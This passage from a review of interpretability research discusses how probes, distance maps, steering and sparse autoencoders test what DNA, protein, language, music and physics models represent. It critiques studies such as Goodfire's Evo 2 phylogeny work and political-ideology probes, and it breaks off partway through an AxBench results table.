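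The study also compared the models' trees with their accuracy on XNLI, a test in several languages of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Across eight models, XNLI accuracy correlated at 0.81 with how well a model's distances matched those in the reference tree. The correlation was only 0.38, and not significant, for a stricter score that counted exactly matching groups. With so few models, the gap between these correlations could be chance. More multilingual training might also improve both the tree and the test scores without one causing the other.

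*Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) built a neighbour-joining tree from distances between languages in M2M-100, a translation model, and the tree grouped the Indo-European languages together. The paper reports a correlation of 0.988 between the original distances and the distances along the tree. This correlation measures how well the tree summarises the distances, not how well it agrees with experts, so it could be just as high even if the tree were historically wrong.

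### How Goodfire looked for bacterial ancestry in Evo 2

Biologists have more detailed reference trees than linguists. The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) bases its bacterial tree on 120 genes, with branch lengths proportional to the number of mutational differences in them. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used distances from this tree to study Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained to predict the next letter of DNA.

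If Goodfire had given Evo 2 the same gene from two related species, the inputs would have been nearly identical and so would the activations, whatever the model had learned. To avoid this, its researchers built one vector per species from random parts of the genome:

1. They took random regions of 4,000 letters from each of more than 2,400 species, covering about 5% of the genome. For a genome of four million letters, this is about 50 regions.
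2. They ran each region through Evo 2 and saved the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxonomic groups had worked best.
3. They averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of each region, so that the model always had at least 2,000 letters of context, and then averaged over the regions.

The cosine similarity between these vectors mostly fell as evolutionary distance rose, but not linearly. Goodfire suspected that the vectors lay on a curved surface, or manifold. A straight line between two distant points on such a surface leaves it, just as a straight line between two distant cities passes under the ground.

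To measure distance along the surface, the researchers linked each species to the 27 others whose vectors were closest to its own by angle. They chose 27 because it was the smallest number that connected all the species. The path distance between any two species is the smallest total angle along a chain of neighbours. If the shortest chain from A to D runs through B and C, with angles of 10, 15 and 20 degrees, the path distance is 45 degrees.

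Path distances rose roughly in line with evolutionary distances, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved the Mycoplasmatales, bacteria with no cell walls and unusually small genomes.

Next, Goodfire trained a linear map from each species' vector to a 10-dimensional space, so that angles in the new space would match evolutionary distances without a path through neighbours. This is a distance probe that uses angles instead of squared lengths. A second training goal was to reconstruct the original vectors, which let the researchers estimate that the 10 dimensions held about 70% of the variation between species.

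To test the map, they held out 20% of the species in about 20 clades, each made up of an ancestor and its descendants.

| Species used for scoring | Correlation with evolutionary distance |
|---|---|
| Species used to fit the map | 0.98 |
| Held-out clades | About 0.9 |

The 0.98 is weak evidence by itself, because a distance probe can fit almost any tree when each vector has more numbers than there are species. The number of layers suggests that Goodfire used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, more than the number of species. Species held out individually scored about as well as the training species, so the map did more than memorise, but many of the held-out species probably had close relatives in the training data.

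The result for held-out clades is more informative, although a held-out family could still have related families in the training data. Goodfire suggests that the correlation falls to 0.9 because each clade has its own direction, which the map can't learn to ignore without training on that clade.

### A weaker result in an independent reproduction

In October 2025, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, repeated the study in four and a half days. They followed the published procedure with 2,458 species and the 7-billion-parameter model. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) compares their correlations with Goodfire's.

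| Measure | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path distance through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Distance in the learned subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction reports confirming the finding qualitatively. Some bacterial classes formed separate clusters, which the learned map made clearer. But the correlation was 0.379, far from the close match Goodfire reported.

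They suggest that the choice of species is the most likely cause. Goodfire did not publish its selection, and the reproduction took species from three parts of Evo 2's training data, which may have covered the bacterial tree unevenly. Sparse regions of the tree would then make the graph of neighbours less reliable. Goodfire also did not report some of the settings it used to train the map.

Another of their explanations doesn't work. They write that Goodfire measured the 0.98 on held-out clades, whereas they scored their own map on its training data. But Goodfire reports 0.98 as the training correlation and about 0.9 for held-out clades. The 0.98 and the 0.504 are therefore comparable, and more of the gap between them remains unexplained than they thought.

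The two studies already differ in the first row of the table, which uses cosine distance. That measure involves no graph and no training, so the difference must come from their species, their vectors or their evolutionary distances. The number of regions sampled may explain it. The reproduction describes its sampling both as 5% of each genome and as five samples per genome. Five regions of 4,000 letters would be 5% of a genome only if it had 400,000 letters, far fewer than most bacteria have. If the reproduction used only five regions, its averages would be much noisier than Goodfire's. Software errors are also possible, since one had silently given wrong results in the reproduction's earlier runs.

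The learned subspace probably has another problem. Each vector has more numbers than there are species, so a linear map should be able to fit its training data much better than 0.504. The poor fit is more likely due to how the map was trained than to what Evo 2 represents. Together, the two studies make the general association plausible, but someone with the same list of species still needs to confirm Goodfire's exact figures.

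### Ancestry or genomic style

Even if Goodfire's figures hold up, Evo 2 may represent genome-wide patterns that related species tend to share, rather than ancestry itself. Using random regions prevents a direct comparison of the same genes, but it does not remove these patterns. For example, bacteria differ in how much of their DNA consists of the letters G and C. They also differ in which codons they use most. Codons are three-letter units that specify the parts of a protein, and several codons can specify the same part.

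Goodfire raised this possibility and compared it to an author's writing style. Its researchers trained a standard prediction method to predict a species' position in the learned subspace from how often each of the 340 possible strings of one to four letters occurs in its genome. The predicted and actual positions had a correlation of about 0.9, so much of the apparent map of evolution can be recovered from these 340 frequencies.

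Goodfire used the frequencies to predict positions in the subspace, which is the DNA equivalent of predicting politeness from word counts. A full baseline would predict evolutionary distances instead, by training the same kind of map on the 340 frequencies and scoring it on the same held-out clades. If that map also reached 0.9, the study would give no reason to think that Evo 2 represents anything about ancestry beyond these frequencies.

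A model can still represent style and use it for prediction. Different species continue the same stretch of DNA differently, so a model that has identified the style of the first 2,000 letters can predict the next ones better. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 does this, and that it may also recognise memorised sequences that identify a species. The styles have biological causes, such as how a cell repairs its DNA and how fast it grows.

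Researchers could separate style from ancestry by choosing species for which the two don't match. For example, some distantly related bacteria have similar letter frequencies, and some close relatives have different ones. If Evo 2 represents ancestry, the close relatives should still be near each other in the subspace. Researchers could also test whether Evo 2 uses the subspace by replacing one species' position in it with another's. If it does, Evo 2 should then predict letters that suit the second species. Goodfire's experiments did not include such a test, and the subspace's low number of dimensions doesn't substitute for one, because a simple summary of letter frequencies can also have few dimensions.

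### Why matching distances does not recover a tree

A more basic objection is that Goodfire's score measures whether distances in the model rise with evolutionary distances, but biologists use a phylogeny mainly to learn which species share a more recent ancestor. A model can score almost perfectly on the distances while doing badly on the branching order.

In an invented example, species A, B, C and D form one group, and E, F, G and H form another. Any two species from different groups are 100 units apart. Within each group, the closest relatives (A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H) are 20 units apart, and all other pairs are 21 units apart. Suppose a model's distances are the same, except that it puts A and C, B and D, E and G, and F and H 20 units apart, and the true closest relatives 21 units apart.

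The correlation between the two sets of distances is above 0.999, because nearly all the variation comes from the gap between the groups. But the tree built from the model's distances gets every pair of closest relatives wrong.

The normalised Robinson-Foulds distance detects this error. Each internal branch of a tree splits the tips into two sets. The score counts the splits that appear in only one of the two trees and divides by the total number of splits in both:

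score = splits found in only one tree / all splits in both trees

Each tree has five splits, and they share only the one between the two groups of four. The other four splits in each tree count as errors, so the score is 8/10, or 0.8. A score of 0 means the trees are identical, and 1 means they have no splits in common.

The 2,400 bacterial species form nearly three million pairs, most of them distantly related. A correlation over all pairs therefore depends mainly on the broad divisions of the tree, and could be high despite many errors near its tips.

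### Trees from protein models

Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, tested branching order directly. They gave models the protein sequences from 1,533 published trees in the TreeBase collection and 9,586 trees of animal gene families in TreeFam. They took one vector per sequence, used neighbour joining to build a tree from the straight-line distances between vectors, and calculated its normalised Robinson-Foulds distance from the reference tree.

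They compared the models with two methods that use no language model. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences have different letters. The traditional method aligns the sequences, so that corresponding positions line up, and then infers a tree with dedicated software. They also trained a small model, Phyla, to produce distances that give the right branching order.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
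|---|---|---|
| Alignment and tree software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ProGen2-XLarge | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On TreeBase, every existing model did worse than Hamming distance. Ektefaie and colleagues describe this as a general failure, but on TreeFam six of the eight existing models did better than Hamming distance. The traditional method was the most accurate on both collections. Its error on TreeBase was still high, at 0.65, so those trees are either hard to recover or partly unreliable as references.

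Phyla has 24 million parameters, compared with 650 million in the smaller ESM2, so size does not explain its advantage. Unlike the other models, it processes all the sequences of a tree together, and its training rewards correct groupings of four sequences. When Ektefaie and colleagues trained the same network to fill in missing letters instead, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79. Learning to predict letters was therefore not enough, even for a network that could compare sequences.

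### How both results can hold

Goodfire's result and the poor trees from protein models are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Goodfire scored distances across a wide range of bacteria, so a model could do well by getting the broad divisions right. Ektefaie and colleagues scored branching order, usually in trees of a few dozen sequences, where small errors in distance can change the tree.

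The inputs also differed. An average over many regions of a genome captures its style well, but a single protein contains much less of it. Genomic style would also help little with a gene family's tree, because when a gene duplicates within an animal, the two copies have separate branches in the tree although they belong to the same genome. Evo 2 learned from DNA, so its result of 0.84 on protein collections is weak evidence of what it could do with genomes.

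Goodfire also fitted a map that picked out the useful dimensions, whereas Ektefaie and colleagues mostly used the models' vectors unchanged. A tree may become visible only after such a map is applied, as with the distance probe for syntax. Ektefaie and colleagues partly tested this by training small networks on top of ESM2. The best version scored 0.77 on TreeBase, almost no improvement, and 0.79 on TreeFam, which was worse than the unchanged vectors' 0.67. This decline is better evidence that this particular training failed than that ESM2 lacks the information.

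Their test on bacteria is the most similar to Goodfire's. They chose 50 groups of ten organisms from GTDB, averaged each organism's vectors over 120 proteins and sorted the organisms into 50 clusters. A score of 1 means that no cluster mixes groups, and random clusters of equal size would score about 0.44. Over five samples, Evo 2 averaged 0.58 when the groups were bacterial classes and 0.82 when they were species. The paper's main results give only 0.64 for species in one sample, which is hard to reconcile with the small variation reported between samples. Even by the higher figures, Evo 2's vectors separate broad groups of bacteria poorly without a fitted map.

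*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, a 2025 preprint by Ektefaie and colleagues, concluded that large-scale sequence modelling does not produce the ability to infer evolutionary relationships. The later version limits this claim to "standard usage", meaning distances between a model's original or fine-tuned vectors. The narrower claim fits their evidence better and leaves open whether a map fitted to Evo 2 could recover the branching order of bacteria that were not used to fit it.

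## Geography, physics, law, medicine, music and politics

A probe learns to reproduce whatever labels it is trained on, so the kind of label available in a field limits what the probe's success shows about a model. A city's latitude is a measurement, a chord's name is a convention among musicians, and a politician's position between left and right is partly a matter of judgement.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

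In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Linear probes then predicted latitude and longitude from these activations. They repeated this for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The probes became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. MLP probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones.

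Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe can score well even if the model has no map. Suppose the activations contain only a separate feature for each country. A latitude probe could give the feature for France a weight of 46 and the feature for Kenya a weight of 0. It would put Lille and Marseille at the same latitude, but it would still be roughly right about most of the world. The geometry would then come from the probe's training labels, not from the model.

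To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training data and had the probe place that country's cities. They scored it by proximity error, the share of places that the probe puts closer to a city's true location than it puts the city itself. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, along with R² for the ordinary test.

| Names | R² | Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
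|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A probe that relied only on country features would have learned no weight for a country left out of its training, so an error of 0.164 is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model might also have features for larger regions, such as Scandinavia. The results for dates are stronger, since leaving out a century of historical figures barely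 changed the error. In New York the error rose almost to the level of guessing, so the results show little sign of a street-level map.

The names also contain clues to location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a town whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in Japan. The main results don't include a predictor that uses only the spelling, which would show how much of the map comes from such clues.

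Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values. The predicted next digit changed for all three works they show, a song, a film and a book. This is causal evidence, but from only three examples, and a neuron that simply favoured certain digits after "19" could have the same effect.

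Later work supports the map but complicates its shape. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the map held up in every model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed the place and date data with a method that doesn't assume a straight timeline. The method searches for any smooth function of the date that a linear probe can predict from the activations, such as one that peaks in the 1980s. In Llama 2 7B, it found several such functions for release dates. The activations may therefore follow a curve through several dimensions, and the calendar year may be only one of the quantities that a linear probe can read from it. If so, the straight timeline in the 2023 study came partly from choosing the calendar year as the label.

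### Newton's law and a model of orbits

Physics has exact quantities and equations that connect them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used these to test whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Their network is a transformer, like most language models, but it has only 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions instead of text. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

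In Newton's theory, a planet's next position follows from the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network used this state by fine-tuning it rather than by probing its activations. They fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, then checked how it extended those answers to other orbits. A network that used the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The network often gave different answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

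They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives the force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and never found Newton's law. For a comparison predictor that received the true state, it found the correct law every time.

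Results from the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without tracking the full state. Different Othello positions can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello games and fine-tuned them to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. The networks seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict which moves were allowed.

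The force test was probably harder for the network than for the comparison predictor, which received the masses directly. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so positions alone barely reveal the mass, but the force is proportional to it. Some of the network's failure may therefore reflect missing information, though this cannot explain the results for Othello, where the moves determine the board completely.

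The main limitation is that these tests measure behaviour after further training, so the activations could contain the state in a form that fine-tuning on small datasets doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues avoided probes because several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. In Othello, for example, earlier researchers got different results depending on whether they labelled pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. An orbit also has equivalent descriptions, such as position and velocity or energy and angular momentum. Even with exact labels, a physicist would therefore have to compare several sets of them and test which the network uses.

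The network's design also affects whether it recovers a physical law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a graph neural network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, after the researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it. In chemistry, they cite a 2025 behavioural study by Yan and colleagues, which found that language models make inconsistent predictions when given the same molecule in different notations. A study of the models' internals could compare the activations for two notations of the same molecule and find the layer, if any, at which they converge.

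### Chords and scales in music generators

Western music theory has precise rules, but its names are conventions. Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, tested Jukebox and three sizes of MusicGen, which generate music as audio. Real recordings mix rhythm, harmony and instruments, so the researchers used a computer to generate clips that each isolate one concept. For example, each of 19 chord progressions appears in 12 keys and on 92 instruments. The program that plays a chord also labels it, which rules out human annotation errors.

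Wei and colleagues averaged the activations over four seconds of audio, trained an MLP probe at each layer and reported the best layer. They compared the results with those of probes trained on traditional audio features, such as the energy at each pitch. The table gives accuracy, except for tempo, where it gives R².

| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen, small | Traditional features |
|---|---|---|---|
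| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.936 |

For the first four concepts, the traditional features do about as well as the models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models learned from music. The medium and large versions of MusicGen averaged 0.914 and 0.929, below the traditional features. Jukebox does clearly better than the traditional features on chord progressions and time signatures, which unfold over time. But a baseline that kept the order of events would be fairer, because averaging the traditional features over the clip discards most of that order, while a model's activations can contain information about earlier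 sounds.

The chord progressions also show how a labeling convention can distort a probe's results. Musicians number chords from the home note of the key, with uppercase numerals for major chords and lowercase ones for minor chords. Two of the 19 progressions are vi–IV–I–V in a major key and i–VI–III–VII in a minor key. The first in C major and the second in A minor are both A minor, F, C, G. The dataset labels the same chords differently because the label depends on which chord counts as home.

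Even a probe that identified every chord perfectly could only choose between these two labels at random, so its expected score would be at most 18/19, or about 0.947. Jukebox's probe scored 0.971, so it must have used something besides the names of the chords, perhaps how high or low the program played each one. In a real song, listeners could use the melody and the surrounding bars to hear one chord as the home chord, but these isolated clips contain neither.

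Wei and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the music, and they did not run the same probes on an untrained network. The study therefore shows that information about rhythm and harmony is available in these models, but not that the models use it to compose.

### Left and right in American politics

Political scientists disagree about what ideology is, but they have a standard measure of it for American lawmakers. DW-NOMINATE uses voting records to place each lawmaker on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on who votes together. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three chat models, each with 7 billion parameters, to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019–2021. They trained a linear probe on every attention head to predict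 the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from the head's activations just before the statement began.

A probe on the best head in each model predicted the scores of held-out politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Without further training, the same probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, as rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

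These results may reflect party membership more than ideology. If every Democrat's score lies to the left of every Republican's, a predictor that uses only each politician's party has a rank correlation with the scores of

√(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of politicians in one party. With equal parties this is 0.87, as high as the best single heads and close to the 0.864 to 0.885 that Kim and colleagues got by combining 32 heads. The assumptions are nearly true of this Congress.

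Party can also explain the result of one of their controls. They replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the left-to-right order, and the best heads still reached about 0.5. The new scores can still separate the parties. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96. The most useful extra test would be to calculate the correlation within each party, where party membership can't contribute to it. The result for news outlets is less vulnerable because outlets don't belong to parties, but a model may still associate an outlet with the politicians who appear on it.

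Kim and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the resulting statements, and its ratings of a sample of 21 agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. Steering strength correlated with rated slant at 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. The resulting positions were not always coherent. When steered to the right, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

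Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same kind of direction affects other political tasks. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labeled more policy statements conservative, as if judging them from its new position. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the sign of the effect also depended on how many heads Zhang changed. Steering had little effect on whether a model playing a liberal or a conservative would vote for Biden or Trump. Zhang takes this as evidence of several partly separate representations of ideology. A simpler explanation is that the words "liberal" and "conservative" in the prompt already determine the answer.

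A newer study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using party itself as the label. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, while the model's direct answers were correct for only 64.4% of tweets. AUROC and accuracy are not comparable, but Tam also reports that the parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The probe would still be more accurate than the model's answers, but by less than the AUROC suggests.

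The probe may also recognise authors. Tam gives Senator Rand Paul's annual December tweet, "Happy Festivus", as an example of a tweet with no partisan signal. A probe trained on his earlier Festivus tweets could still label the next one Republican, unless all his tweets are in either the training data or the test data.

Tam's steering experiments had strong but uneven effects. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when steered to the left, but when steered to the right it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman. Yet when Tam steered it to the right on repealing Obamacare, it listed medical organisations that oppose repeal. When Tam removed the direction, the model described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care, so removal did not make it neutral.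 Tam suggests, among other explanations, that partisanship takes up more than one dimension.

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses several political dimensions instead of a single axis. The paper reports vectors that separate these dimensions in eight open models and can steer the models' answers. Several dimensions suit political opinion better than one, because a person can favour both high public spending and strict immigration rules. They also require more human judgement, since researchers have to decide which dimensions exist and which statements belong to each.

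Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less polarised countries, where a single left-right scale describes politics less well. Nourji (2026) extended this kind of probing to the European Parliament, and calls it an open question whether models represent other political systems in the same way as American politics.

### What labels law and medicine can offer

The fields differ in what their labels leave undecided even when a probe predicts them well.

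| Field | Label | Basis of the label | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Coordinates | Measurement | Whether the model stores positions or membership of regions |
| Physics | Masses, velocities, forces | Measurement and equations | Which of several equivalent descriptions the model uses |
| Music | Names of chords and progressions | Convention | Whether the probe detects harmony or how the program played the notes |
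| Politics | Voting scores, ratings of news outlets | Votes and human judgement | Whether the concept is ideology, party or reputation |

The meaning of a mismatch between a probe's prediction and the label also varies by field. If a probe puts Lyon in Spain, the prediction is wrong. If it labels the chords A minor, F, C, G as a progression in C major when the dataset gives the key as A minor, both answers are defensible. In politics, the label itself may be wrong. If a left-wing Democrat rejects her own party's bill as too timid, she votes with the Republicans, and her DW-NOMINATE score moves towards the centre. A probe that places her further left would score worse against that label, though many political scientists would agree with the placement.

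Bau Lab's essay on research questions says that almost no interpretability research examines how models represent concepts from law or medicine, and names legal precedent as unexplored. A single legal concept such as precedent can need more than one kind of label. Whether an earlier decision binds a court depends partly on the hierarchy of courts, which follows settled rules, and partly on whether the two cases are similar enough, which the parties often dispute. A researcher could label the hierarchy from a chart of the courts, but would need several lawyers to label the similarity, and a record of where they disagreed.

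Binding precedent and burden of proof would each need their own control. A probe for binding precedent could succeed by detecting the name of a supreme court, so some examples should keep the court but change a fact so that the earlier case no longer applies. Burden of proof is easier to label but has a similar problem. The prosecution normally bears the burden in a criminal trial, so a probe could score well by distinguishing criminal cases from civil ones. Defences that shift the burden to the accused would provide better examples.

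*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) applies Gurnee and Tegmark's approach to the human body, testing whether Llama 2 represents the positions of 117 anatomical landmarks. The landmarks' coordinates come from software that outlines organs and bones in a reference body. With so few landmarks, only the results for held-out ones count as evidence. Some names also contain part of the answer, such as the side of the body in "left kidney".

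In an essay, Bau Lab asks whether a model that offers a diagnosis reasons from symptoms to the disease process behind them or matches surface features. To test this, researchers would need case notes with a reliable diagnosis. A biopsy can provide one for many cancers, but many psychiatric diagnoses depend on a clinician's assessment, and clinicians can disagree. The notes would also have to stop before treatment begins, because otherwise a probe for bacterial pneumonia could succeed by detecting the word "antibiotics".

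## Concepts supplied by experts compared with features discovered automatically

Most of the studies so far could only find concepts that researchers had labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers try to name them afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and fits them in by giving them directions that partly overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. In the standard design, as Jørgensen and Hansen explain in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), an encoder first turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z:

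z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ sets weak values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_dec holds one direction per feature, and b_dec is a learned constant. Training minimises

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which λ is the amount added to the loss for each active feature. Without this penalty, the network could rebuild every activation from thousands of features at once, and few of them would mean anything on their own.

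Suppose there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and λ is 0.5. The first two features together rebuild the activation (2, 1.8) exactly, with a loss of 1. The third feature alone, at strength 1.9, gives (1.9, 1.9). Its squared error is 0.02 and its loss is 0.52, so training favours the single feature despite the small error.

Some sparse autoencoders fix the number of active features instead of penalising it. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for the protein model ESMC that expands 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features and keeps exactly 64 features active for each amino acid.

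### How a feature gets its name

Features discovered automatically have numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what they share. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

Automatic descriptions of features can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations. It was not active on the French phrase, so it represents the English expression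 rather than a kind of room.

Where experts have already annotated the data, researchers can compare features with the annotations. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions where the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 amino acids, 80 of them in binding sites, and the proteins have 160 binding-site amino acids in total, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

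### Features in models of proteins and DNA

*InterPLM* (2024), by Simon and Zou, applied this comparison to ESM-2, a protein model, using annotations from the Swiss-Prot database. Features from a sparse autoencoder matched the annotations better than single neurons did. They also matched better than features from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, so the matches depend on training. According to the ESMC paper, *InterPLM* found thousands of interpretable features, including ones for binding sites and functional domains.

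Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes similar work on the DNA model Evo 2. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the model's 32 layers, using equal amounts of DNA from organisms with and without a cell nucleus. Some features matched stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and others matched viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Most surprisingly, some matched the places where the resulting protein folds into a helix or a sheet, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA.

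A match between a feature and an annotation needs the same checks as a probe. With 32,768 features and many annotations, some pairs will agree by luck, so researchers should score the pairs they choose on new genomes. A feature could also match an annotation by detecting simple statistics. Protein-coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three letters, and some amino acids are more common in helices than in sheets. Goodfire reported early signs that the features could steer Evo 2, but said this was considerably more complex than steering a language model.

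### What an unmatched feature might mean

A feature may have no match because the database is incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 by 2025, because identifying one takes slow laboratory work. The feature may also match a different kind of annotation. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features in a small ESM-2 model correspond to the local geometry of the folded protein instead of its function.

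A feature that appears to match no known concept may cover only part of one, mix several, or come from the sparse autoencoder itself. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A biologist would have reason to think that the feature represents something unknown only after ruling out these explanations.

A biologist could begin by training a second sparse autoencoder from another random seed to see whether the feature reappears. They could then collect proteins that activate it strongly, choosing distantly related families so that common ancestry doesn't explain the resemblance. They could mark the active positions on the folded structures, since positions far apart in the sequence may touch in the folded protein. If amino-acid frequencies cannot predict where the feature is active, the biologist could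 propose a function, such as binding zinc, and test it in the laboratory by checking whether mutating the active positions weakens the binding more than mutating similar inactive ones.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features pointed to known causes, such as the chemical bonds that hold parts of the protein together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising, which are candidates for experiments. The paper says that interpreting features still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts.

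*PLM-eXplain* combines biological properties hand-crafted by experts with a search for features that those properties don't capture. It divides a protein model's activations into a part that corresponds to the properties and a remainder that they do not describe. Searching the remainder would avoid rediscovering concepts the experts had already supplied.

### Detecting known concepts with and without labels

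When researchers already know which concept they want, they can compare the two approaches directly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this at two layers in each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A larger language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed training were trained on 144 labelled examples. The detection test included hard cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

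In the steering test, the researchers added the concept's direction while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table gives averages over the four layers.

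| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
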